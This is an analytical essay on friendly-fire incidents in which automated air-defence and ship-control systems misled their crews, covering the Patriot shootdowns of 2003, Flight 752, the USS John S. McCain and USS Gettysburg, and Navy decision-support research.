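The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider air picture. The board of inquiry thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the force. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked the links and software to match one another's tracks, and a battery could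 be "very much alone".

The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board says about a minute. Hawley gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators. They may be timing different things, such as the whole approach and the final decision. Even a minute leaves little time to relay an enquiry through another unit, but simply waiting could have helped, because the board believed the computer would probably have changed its label as the Tornado's path changed. Patriot crews, however, learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also risky, since a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming.

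The two governments explained the loss differently. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the RAF Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. On the same day, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the American Patriot system's broad criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside the transponder.

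### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a second look before firing.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when two Patriot missiles killed him near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the investigation. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command centre, which designated it a missile too. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and judged that it was heading for them. Each report made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident".

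The second battery had its own radar, so its report looks like independent confirmation. But Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, and interference can mislead two radars together. Theodore Postol, a weapons specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out one way this could happen. A radar finds distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from a similar radar nearby bounces off the same aircraft, the first radar may time that echo as if it were its own, and a "ghost" appears at the wrong distance. The ghost is displaced by

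(c × dt + dR) / 2,

where c is the speed of light, dt is how much later the second radar sent its pulse, and dR is how much farther that radar is from the aircraft. If both radars are equally far away and the second pulse left 100 microseconds later, the ghost lies 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. If that delay then shrank by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost would appear to approach 1,500 metres per second faster than the aircraft, and could look like a missile.

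Postol's explanation is an outsider's hypothesis. If it is right, the batteries may have caused each other's errors, and their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, just as agreement between operators is weaker evidence when they copy one another's reports.

The accounts also conflict over whether anyone decided to fire. In the Post's account, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's, the tactical director there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The director had either forgotten or never known that this order would make the batteries fire, because they were in automatic mode. The second look that commanders wanted before firing depended on a control that also removed the last barrier to launching.

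Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged a jet. The PAC-3, the newer type of Patriot interceptor, carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. In his account, the interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on White's aircraft nearby. Postol told MIT Technology Review (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005) that the interceptors in two cases had made large course corrections to reach friendly aircraft, which fits Hawley's account. Central Command's version, in which operators took the jet itself for a missile, implies that a real object was mislabeled, whereas Hawley's implies that the object on the screen did not exist.

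### What 18 per cent measures

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, chance has a large effect on that percentage. If each engagement had the same independent risk of hitting a friendly aircraft, a standard 95 per cent interval for that risk would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a television investigation, counts three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. That count probably includes an American F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to. The pilot fired at the battery, believing it was an enemy's.

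The 18 per cent is a share of engagements, so it is a poor measure of how often Patriot misidentified an aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and roughly one sortie in 20,000 ended in a Patriot shootdown, a rate that would be tolerable in many machines. The share was high because Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile. If Iraq had fired 90 and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2 per cent of engagements.

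About 60 Patriot batteries were watching the air traffic, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even a very rare fault would be likely to kill someone.

The figure also leaves out false labels that nobody acted on. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery, described operators watching ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled missiles. Crews evidently held fire on some of these, but a count of engagements omits those correct decisions.

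A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's findings confirmed the system had performed as designed. This may well be true for the Tornado, since the aircraft met the criteria in the software, but the fault was in those criteria.

### When the crew adds nothing to the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for Army air defence training, asked Hawley's laboratory how such incidents had become almost inevitable in his branch. The team read the inquiry files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

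They found that a series of operational tests had already shown the software's tendency to misclassify tracks, but developers had not fully fixed it and the warnings had not reached the training courses. The Army assumed operators would make up for the fault, and testers never checked whether they could. Army personnel practice also put inexperienced soldiers in key posts.

The Army's board of inquiry, whose classified report Hawley quotes, criticised the training for "rote drills" and thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the crew had completed their training, but the British board also found that it had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

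Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. A little arithmetic makes the point. If the software produces f dangerous false labels and the crew catches a fraction c of them, the number of wrongful shots is

f × (1 − c).

A crew that catches nine in ten false labels prevents most of the harm, but a crew that approves every label has a c of zero, and the result is the same as if no one were in the van. Semi-automatic mode offers no protection in that case, because the crew presses the button as a matter of routine.

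Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about this use of automation in a 1992 paper and the 2003 shootdowns seemed to prove him right. The Defense Science Board supports him, as it also blamed a largely automatic way of operating and crews who had learned to trust the software. Neither Hawley nor the Board establishes that a better crew would have spared the Tornado in the time available, and controlled experiments are better suited to measuring the effect of automation bias. Hawley has become less hopeful, and now thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

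The first phase of his project led to about five more years of work on the crews and their controls, which he describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The clearest gain was a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement without the awkward step of putting launchers on standby. The Army also tried out a fire coordination centre, modelled on a warship's combat information centre, so that two people in a van would no longer decide alone whether to fire.

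Retraining was less successful. Soldiers in a unit preparing for a major test of new software in 2006 completed the scheduled training but did not reach the required performance. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the lost or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".

The team then worked with the Air Defense School on a different kind of course, in which expert operators coached soldiers from a working Patriot unit through repeated practice on difficult cases. The results were good. Units could later obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

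According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching soldiers to question its labels. But courses were not much longer, operators still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors recurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. During the 2003 war, the Air Force had taken away Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, after White's death. No more ballistic missiles came, so the risk of that decision was never tested. The wider problem remains. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) reports that Kuwait shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, in what Central Command called apparent friendly fire.

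### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops. Expecting retaliation, it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units around Tehran. Janes identifies the unit that hit Flight 752 as a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle belonging to the Revolutionary Guards.

A mobile radar measures direction relative to its own vehicle. To convert this to a compass bearing, the system needs the vehicle's heading, so the crew must align it with north after each move. Iran says that this unit moved at 04:54 local time and that its crew misaligned the system. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) puts the error at 107 degrees, while Iran's final report in 2021 puts it at 105.

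Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off at about 06:12 from Imam Khomeini airport and flew north-west towards the launcher. When the operator detected it, its true bearing was 143 degrees, roughly south-east. His screen showed

143 + 107 = 250 degrees,

which is west-south-west, towards Iraq. The same sum for the aircraft's course is less tidy. Its true course was 309 degrees, and adding 107 gives 416, or 56 after a full circle, while the Iranian investigators report 52. The figures agree only to within a few degrees, which may be as good as the recordings allow.

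An error of this kind rotates the whole picture around the launcher. The aircraft's distance, height and speed would all have been correct, and it was getting closer, but its direction was false. On that night, an object approaching from the airport was probably an airliner, while one approaching from the direction of Iraq could easily be the expected attack.

The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and reported it 25 seconds later, but the report did not get through. He fired 20 seconds after that, without having received an answer. The missile exploded near the aircraft at 06:14:59. The aircraft was still on his radar, so he fired again at 06:15:11. It crashed at 06:18:23. Investigators give these times a margin of error of three seconds.

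### Checks that could have stopped the missile

| Check | What it offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment after the move | Prevention of the error | The crew got it wrong |
| Earlier departures | Airliners appearing from the wrong direction | Nobody corrected the alignment |
| Report to the coordination centre | Comparison with flights the centre had cleared | The message did not get through |
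| The aircraft's behaviour | A normal height, path and transponder signal | The operator classed it as a threat |
| The rule against firing without permission | A delay, whatever the screen showed | The operator fired |
| The half-minute between missiles | Another chance to ask | He fired again |

Any one identified aircraft would have exposed the misalignment, because the error was the same for every track. An officer who knew a flight was leaving the airport to the south-east, but saw it on the screen in the south-west, could have found the error by subtracting one bearing from the other. FlightGlobal notes that four flights took off after the launcher moved and before 05:40, which makes it puzzling that the operator singled out Flight 752. Iran answers that the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If so, the operator had little or no ordinary traffic to compare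 the flight with.

The coordination centre was in the best position to notice the error. Iran's one precaution for flights from Tehran was to require military approval of each departure before the engines started, and the centre had approved Flight 752 about 20 minutes before the shootdown. If the operator's report had arrived, the centre would have heard of a target at a position where there was probably no aircraft, while an airliner it had cleared was somewhere else. A list of departures on the operator's own screen would have helped him less, because the displayed track would not have matched any of them.

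The transponder is a less certain check. Iranian investigators say that its signals "were received properly", but do not say whether the launcher received them.

### Iran's account and Canada's

The Iranian investigators describe four events, all of which had to occur for the shootdown to happen: the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the unauthorised launch. Three of the four were errors by the launcher's crew or its operator. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, the final report added that Iran's precautions had failed because of an "unanticipated error" in identifying threats.

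Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, set up its own team of officials. Their report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), accepts much of this. The team thought a misalignment was likely, found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, and saw no evidence of a planned attack. But they argued that a misalignment alone should not have brought down an airliner, and that the unit's immediate command should have noticed an error of 105 degrees.

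Nine aircraft left the airport before Flight 752 that day, eight of them after Iran's missile attack, and Iran's rules required operators to check targets with their command. The Canadian team therefore thought it very likely that the operator and the command had discussed several of these flights, and that the command had missed several chances to spot the error. The team also doubted that a launcher would have been on standby during such an alert.

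This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the unit was active and that the operator was following the rules he later broke. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the same report, calls it only "conceivable" that he mistook earlier departures for hostile targets and tried to report them. Iran could settle the question by publishing the unit's records.

But Canada's case does not depend on the earlier flights. Even on Iran's account, the precaution for departing airliners worked only if the launcher had contact with the centre, and the link failed on the night of the highest alert. Iranian officers have suggested that the system was overloaded. The Canadian team found this plausible and found no evidence of jamming. A surge of communications traffic during an alert is foreseeable, and the command was responsible for providing a backup. With the link down, the airliners' safety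 depended on one man obeying the rule not to fire.

The Iranian investigators had themselves argued that removing the people at fault without changing the conditions that led them into error would let others repeat it. That is a good reason to examine the command, but Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board ruled military activities out of scope. Canada's criticism is also part of a claim for reparations, so Canada had reason to stress the state's failings over the operator's.

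### An error in the design and an error in the set-up

The Tornado's false label came from criteria that programmers had written long before the war, and any battery running the same software could have repeated it. A single crew would find such a fault hard to see, but it is relatively easy to find in testing because testers can fly friendly aircraft past a battery repeatedly. Tests had already revealed Patriot's classification problem. Flight 752's false bearing existed in only one vehicle, for about 80 minutes by Iran's account. A single comparison with a known airliner would have revealed that error, which no test of the Tor's design would have found.

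The remedies differ too. Tighter criteria protect friendly aircraft but make the software more likely to miss a real anti-radiation missile of an unexpected type, so someone has to choose between the two dangers. Confirming the alignment before a launcher can fire takes only a little time.

In both cases, the operators could reason well from what they saw and still be wrong. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol and a closing track, received no IFF reply, and had a rule that allowed self-defence. The Iranian operator saw an unidentified aircraft approaching from the direction of the expected attack. The crews needed a fact from outside their own equipment, such as another unit's track or a list of departures matched to true positions, because better reasoning alone would not have saved either aircraft.

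The two cases differ in the decision to fire. The Patriot crew followed their rules, and the British board faulted those rules. On the evidence so far, the Iranian operator fired without permission. The requirement to get permission guards against an operator who is confident but mistaken, so a reasonable belief about the aircraft might excuse the identification but does not excuse the launch.

### What the investigators withheld

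None of these inquiries published enough raw data for an outsider to retrace the error. The British summary covers only the RAF's board. It omits the speeds, heights and angles that Patriot used to classify a track as an anti-radiation missile, and it includes only five of the board's 12 recommendations. The full Defense Science Board report is classified.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on White's death, and the summary did not explain why the operators saw a missile. The command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. He attributes that recommendation to hindsight bias. Raytheon and members of the Defense Science Board declined MIT Technology Review's requests for interviews.

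Iran withheld more information about Flight 752. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), Kathy Fox and Natacha Van Themsche of Canada's Transportation Safety Board call the misalignment plausible but say Iran had supplied no evidence for it. Iran's final report did not explain how the misalignment arose, what training the operator had, or why he could not reach his command. Iran let Canadian investigators visit the site and attend the reading of the flight recorders in Paris, but they could not listen to the cockpit recording or examine the flight data directly.

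The Canadian team checked its conclusions against classified intelligence. Readers cannot tell which of its "very likely" findings rest on that intelligence and which it inferred from Iran's published rules.

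## Crews that misread the state of their own equipment: USS John S. McCain and USS Gettysburg

The launcher crew near Tehran misjudged an airliner because they had misjudged their own vehicle. Crews on two American warships made similar errors. In August 2017 the bridge crew of the destroyer John S. McCain believed their steering had failed when it was working, and the ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea while their IFF was failing, which they believed was working.

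The McCain's computers recorded almost second by second which station was in control, so investigators could compare what the crew believed about their equipment with its true state. This makes the case useful here even though the crew were not identifying aircraft.

### How the McCain's crew came to believe they had lost steering

According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, sailors could steer the ship from five places, two of them side by side on the bridge. The sailor at the helm turned the wheel and normally set the speed of the propellers too. A second sailor in the next seat, the lee helm, could take over the speed, the steering or both. The Navy had installed these touch-screen controls in 2016.

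In the usual computer-assisted mode, steering moved between stations only after sailors at both had pressed a button. In backup manual mode, sailors at one station could take control of steering without the consent of those at the other, so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

Miller, Rose and colleagues, in an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the captain preferred backup mode because the system kept reporting steering faults, most of them false alarms. In August 2017 alone, it issued alerts 63 times. After another false alarm at about 04:35 on the morning of the collision, the captain switched to backup mode, which gave him more direct control.

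At about 05:19 the John S. McCain's commanding officer saw that the helmsman, who had steered the ship alone only six times, was struggling to handle course and speed together. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm, but steering control moved too, and nobody noticed. The courses below come from the Singapore report and the exact times from Miller and colleagues.

| Time | Event | Station in control of steering | Course |
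|---|---|---|---|
| 05:20 | Crew begin to transfer speed control | Helm | 230° |
| 05:20:39 | Helmsman reports loss of steering | Lee helm | 228° |
| 05:22 | Captain orders 10 knots; only the left propeller slows | Lee helm | 216° |
| 05:23:01 | Sailor in the stern presses an override button | Stern station | 194° |
| 05:23:27 | Stern station takes control a second time | Stern station | 183° |
| 05:23:58 | Tanker hits the McCain | Stern station | 177° |

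The helmsman was right that his wheel had no effect, but "loss of steering" has a broader meaning, and the crew responded as if the ship's steering had broken down. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* state that steering "was never physically lost". The Singapore investigators found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had actually failed.

The ship turned left because the helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to stay on course, and the transfer returned the rudder to the centre. Uneven propeller speeds then made the turn sharper. The transfer had also separated the throttles, which had been "ganged" at the helm so that moving one moved both. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds. He remembered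 ticking the box that rejoined the throttles, but the Navy and the NTSB both found that they had stayed separate.

### The displays that could have corrected them

Each sailor's screen showed which station controlled steering, in a small box of green text slightly larger than 12-point type. Either sailor would have discovered the mistake by reading that box. ProPublica built a three-dimensional replica of the two stations and concluded that this setting and the throttle setting were both easy to miss. Timing trained sailors as they looked for the settings would be a better test.

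The captain remembered staring in confusion at one accurate instrument, which showed the rudder at zero while the ship swung left. The reading made sense if the propellers were turning the ship, and the ship's data show the left shaft at 66 revolutions a minute and the right at 90 at one point. But the officers concentrated on the steering because it had given trouble so often. The false alarms had already led the captain to choose a mode with fewer safeguards, and they then made a steering failure seem the obvious explanation.

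According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing the override button on the bridge console would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision. Many of the crew wrongly thought this button sent control to the stern. When an officer ordered the stern station to take over, a sailor there correctly pressed the stern button. A sailor on the bridge, meaning to help, then pressed the bridge button, which returned control to the bridge.

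When the stern station regained control, the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. Singapore's investigators attribute this to a steering test after which nobody centred the rudder. The Maritime Executive says that the station was already at that setting and its helmsman did not know. If so, he too was mistaken about the equipment.

The crew also failed to give nearby ships the radio warning that the captain's standing orders required. Even the mistaken report would have been useful to the tanker's crew, because a warship whose crew cannot control its course is dangerous whatever the cause.

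Nobody has established who transferred the steering. All three sailors at the controls denied touching anything that could have done it. The NTSB thought someone had probably taken control from the lee helm, and it ruled out a malfunction based on the system's own logs. A software fault might have gone unrecorded, but the transfer did not require one, because in backup mode a single accidental touch could cause it.

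The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) advised destroyers with this system to use computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. That is sensible, but this captain had given up on those modes because of false alarms, so the advice depends on fixing the alarms. The Navy told destroyer captains to divide steering and speed between two sailors, as this captain had done. The NTSB had criticised him for changing the controls so close to other ships, so the lesson may be to make the same change earlier. The Navy also decided to fit physical throttles and simpler screens.

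### The faults aboard the Gettysburg

The Gettysburg directed air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On 21 December 2024 the carrier's jets attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who fired back drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Early the next morning, local time, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first was fired at a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew of two ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

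TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the loss puzzling, partly because the Gettysburg had far better sensors and networks than the Vincennes had in 1988. The Navy's 152-page investigation, released in December 2025 with many conclusions blacked out, describes serious problems with that equipment. The sequence below draws on TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and an Air Force Times account. The times appear to be Greenwich time, and the effects are partly inferred.

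| When | What went wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | IFF failed intermittently | Friendly aircraft could appear without a friendly reply |
| Preceding weeks, and about 18:00–21:00 that night | The Link 16 data link dropped out | Aircraft's reports of their own position and identity could go missing |
| Until shortly before the firing | The ship reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed | Operators had less time to follow each track |
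| That night | The E-2D early-warning aircraft had radar trouble | The ship had a weaker second view |
| As the jets returned | A new watch took over without knowing about the IFF fault | Operators trusted the missing replies |
| 23:25–23:26 | The ship fired at two jets | One jet lost, one narrowly missed |
| From 23:25 | The strike group gave no ceasefire order for almost five minutes | Other friendly aircraft remained at risk |

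The IFF sometimes displayed old replies, failed to display encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that lets ships combine their radar data. Crews usually check a track that shows no reply by comparing it with other tracks, but an intermittent fault like this can defeat that check because most friendly aircraft still show replies.

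Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion post written before the investigation came out, says that CEC was down that night and that a working CEC would have removed any chance of the mistake. The second claim is too strong, because a crew may still misidentify an aircraft even when better radar data places it more accurately.

Some of the confusion began with the flight plan. The Gettysburg did not help plan the attack, and the air wing's defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. After the Houthis responded, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to intercept drones and missiles. This surprised the captain, who called his superiors with concerns. As aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly jet had landed.

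If no friendly aircraft remained in the air, as the crew believed, an unidentified track approaching the carrier was probably an attacker. A jet coming in to land would also head toward the carrier, as a missile aimed at it would. Air Force Times reports that the jets were labeled "unknown", while TWZ says the crew identified the first as a cruise missile. Neither account explains who changed the label or why.

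The ship had also practised little with the group it was defending. It had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group, and had been back in the Red Sea for only three days. One strike group official told investigators that they had wanted a joint exercise longer than two days, so that crews could find out what failed and try something else.

### Fault reports that did not reach the next watch

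Several of the ship's operators told investigators about frequent IFF problems, yet those on duty during the shootdown did not know that the system was failing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning to the carrier. Information about the faults had also not been passed properly up the chain of command. The new operators could see the tracks the old watch had been following but did not know how far to trust the IFF information attached to them.

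A hypothetical calculation shows how much that knowledge was worth. Suppose a contact during the attack is either a missile or a friendly jet, with odds of 1 to 4 that it is a missile. A working IFF gets a reply from 95 friendly jets in 100 and never from a missile. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a jet, so the odds become

1/4 × 20 = 5 to 1, or 83 per cent.

Now suppose the ship's IFF fails half the time. A friendly jet will appear silent in 50 per cent of cases because of the ship's equipment, and in another 2.5 per cent because the jet does not answer. Silence is now only about 1.9 times as likely from a missile, and the odds become

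1/4 × 1.9 ≈ 0.48 to 1, or 32 per cent.

An operator who knows about the fault should therefore draw a very different conclusion from a blank reply than one who does not. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake about Link 16. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. Because of that belief, a jet missing from both systems seemed to have failed two separate checks, although known faults could have caused both absences.

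Knowing about the IFF fault might not have been enough to stop the launch, since 32 per cent is still above the 10 per cent threshold for firing if a captain considers a missed missile nine times as bad as a wrongful shot. But it would have given the captain a strong reason to look for other evidence, and the investigation found that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft to be friendly.

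Requiring each new watch to read and sign a written list of faults on the relevant consoles would be a simple safeguard. An automatic warning beside each missing reply would be better, provided the system could detect its own failures. Neither would help if operators had grown used to ignoring warnings, as the McCain's crew had reason to do.

### Almost five minutes without a ceasefire

The strike group's command had its first sign of trouble at 23:25, when its military lawyer noticed friendly "blue tracks" where the crew had identified a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who oversaw the group's operations, did not order anyone to cancel the engagement or cease fire.

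Both launches happened within about a minute, so a prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet. It might have prevented the second launch, and it would have protected the aircraft still in the air. The Gettysburg had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so they might not have obeyed an order from the strike group either.

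The blue tracks show that someone in the strike group could see a friendly identification at about the time of the firing. The published accounts do not establish how long the identification had been visible, or whether the Gettysburg could see it too. If it appeared before the first launch, the main failure was in passing it to the cruiser, but if it appeared only afterwards, nobody yet had the information that could have stopped the shot.

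### How much the IFF fault explains

A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not confined to the Gettysburg. Another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That figure covers Aegis faults in general, so the IFF repair may account for only part of it.

More than 30 Navy surface warships took part in the fighting. If most had the same fault and did not shoot down friendly jets, the fault alone cannot explain what happened on the Gettysburg. It probably became dangerous in combination with the data link failures, the change of watch and the belief that every jet had landed. But a count of shootdowns leaves out the times another crew nearly fired, so the risk on the other ships may have been higher than it looked.

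U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. All of this may be accurate, but the summary's account of the shootdown does not mention the equipment, even though the ship's IFF had been failing for weeks.

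### What "low situational awareness" explains

The Gettysburg investigation concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. The Navy had also listed a loss of situational awareness among the causes of the McCain collision. The phrase explains little about either incident because it applies equally well to the McCain's crew, who did not know which seat controlled the rudder, and to the Gettysburg's crew, who did not know that their IFF was unreliable.

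The phrase can also become circular. A captain who fires at a friendly jet by mistake must have misunderstood the situation, so if the shot is the only evidence of low awareness, the finding restates the result. Researchers avoid this in simulators by pausing the exercise before people act and asking them what they think each track is. Investigators cannot do that afterwards, but they can look for signs from before the shot. There was at least one on the Gettysburg, where the captain had been surprised to learn that strike jets were taking on a defensive role.

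The finding of "low situational awareness" is more useful when divided into particular beliefs, because on its own it suggests only that the captain should have been more aware. People aboard thought that the IFF and Link 16 were working and that all the jets had landed. An investigator can ask where each belief came from, who knew better and what stopped the correction from arriving. The answers point to specific repairs, such as a fault list at the change of watch or a confirmed count of aircraft still in the air.

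The investigators also judged his decision against the "totality of information available" to him. That standard is demanding in hindsight, because information known to one sailor may never have reached the captain. Their criticism of the earlier period was better founded, because the faults had persisted for weeks and they found that he could have understood and reduced the risk before that night. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but also said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him from command the following month and redacted the penalties given to others.

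Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's equipment and limited proficiency. He was describing a decision that someone could have made differently, for example by delaying the attack until the ships had trained together or the IFF was reliable.

### The Gulf shootdowns of 2026

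Much less is public about the three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. Central Command described the losses as "apparent friendly fire", which does not explain their cause. No full investigation appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the jets answered IFF queries, whether the Kuwaiti crews had their flight plans, or whether the two countries' systems were sharing tracks.

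On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Central Command's preliminary finding was that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The command said Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles towards commercial ships and American forces.

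Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) says that friendly fire shot the jet down, and Pitas and Lang's *Another American aircraft brought down F-16* (2026) reports that another American aircraft was responsible. Frank's *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (2026) reports that officials have not identified the second aircraft, disclosed whether it fired a weapon or explained the mistake. Iranian officials had already claimed that another American aircraft brought down the jet.

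The Pentagon announced two days after the crash that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, argued that there is nothing friendly about such an attack and that forces deserve the most accurate terminology. He defined the new term as friendly units engaging American or allied forces.

The old phrase is awkward, but it makes clear that the attacker and the victim were on the same side. In ordinary English, "incorrect targeting" could also describe an attack on an airliner or an empty building. The term also draws attention to the crew that chose the target, although the error may have started earlier, with a failed transponder, a missing data link message or a wrong label from another unit. Central Command says that a full investigation of the F-16's loss is under way.

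## Experiments on how people use machine identifications

In a simulator, researchers can show crews the same contacts, tell only some of them about a fault such as a failing IFF, and compare what they do. If the informed crews are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the information. An investigator cannot rerun the Gettysburg's last minutes with a watch team that knows about the failing IFF. Researchers can also record every decision, including the correct ones missing from accident files, and so calculate how often people make mistakes.

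### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, Congress funded research that became a Navy programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers first measured how experienced crews performed with their existing equipment. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes tests of six teams in four simulated scenarios set in crowded coastal waters, where aircraft of uncertain intent approached the ship and might ignore its warnings. (Susan Hutchins, the lead author, is not the Edwin Hutchins who studied navigation.)

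Navy experts counted an error as tactically significant if it could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The teams averaged 14 such errors, with a range from 9 to 22, and took only about half the actions that their rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as doing nothing about an aircraft that had come close enough to fire.

Of the errors that the researchers attributed to a loss of situation awareness, 29 per cent were improper warnings, often to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace. Only two, or 3 per cent, were wrongful shots. The researchers counted them as wrongful because the crews had skipped a required identification or warning, not necessarily because the aircraft should have been spared. The tests therefore produced little direct evidence about the mistake that prompted them.

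*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes memory errors by experienced officers who were in no danger. They mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and confused climbing aircraft with descending ones. Some kept their first assessment of a track throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. These mistakes cannot settle what happened in 1988, but they make it easier to believe that someone on the Vincennes misremembered the airliner's climb without being confused by a second track 4474.

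### What the new displays changed

Morrison's team designed a display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting on the captain's behalf. One panel plotted a track's height against its distance over time, so the officers did not have to remember earlier readings. Another listed the actions due for that track, and a third set out the evidence for and against the current assessment. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

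Eight expert teams each worked through two scenarios with the new display and two without it, for a total of 32 runs. At set points, the experimenters asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, the officers named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against an imminent threat.

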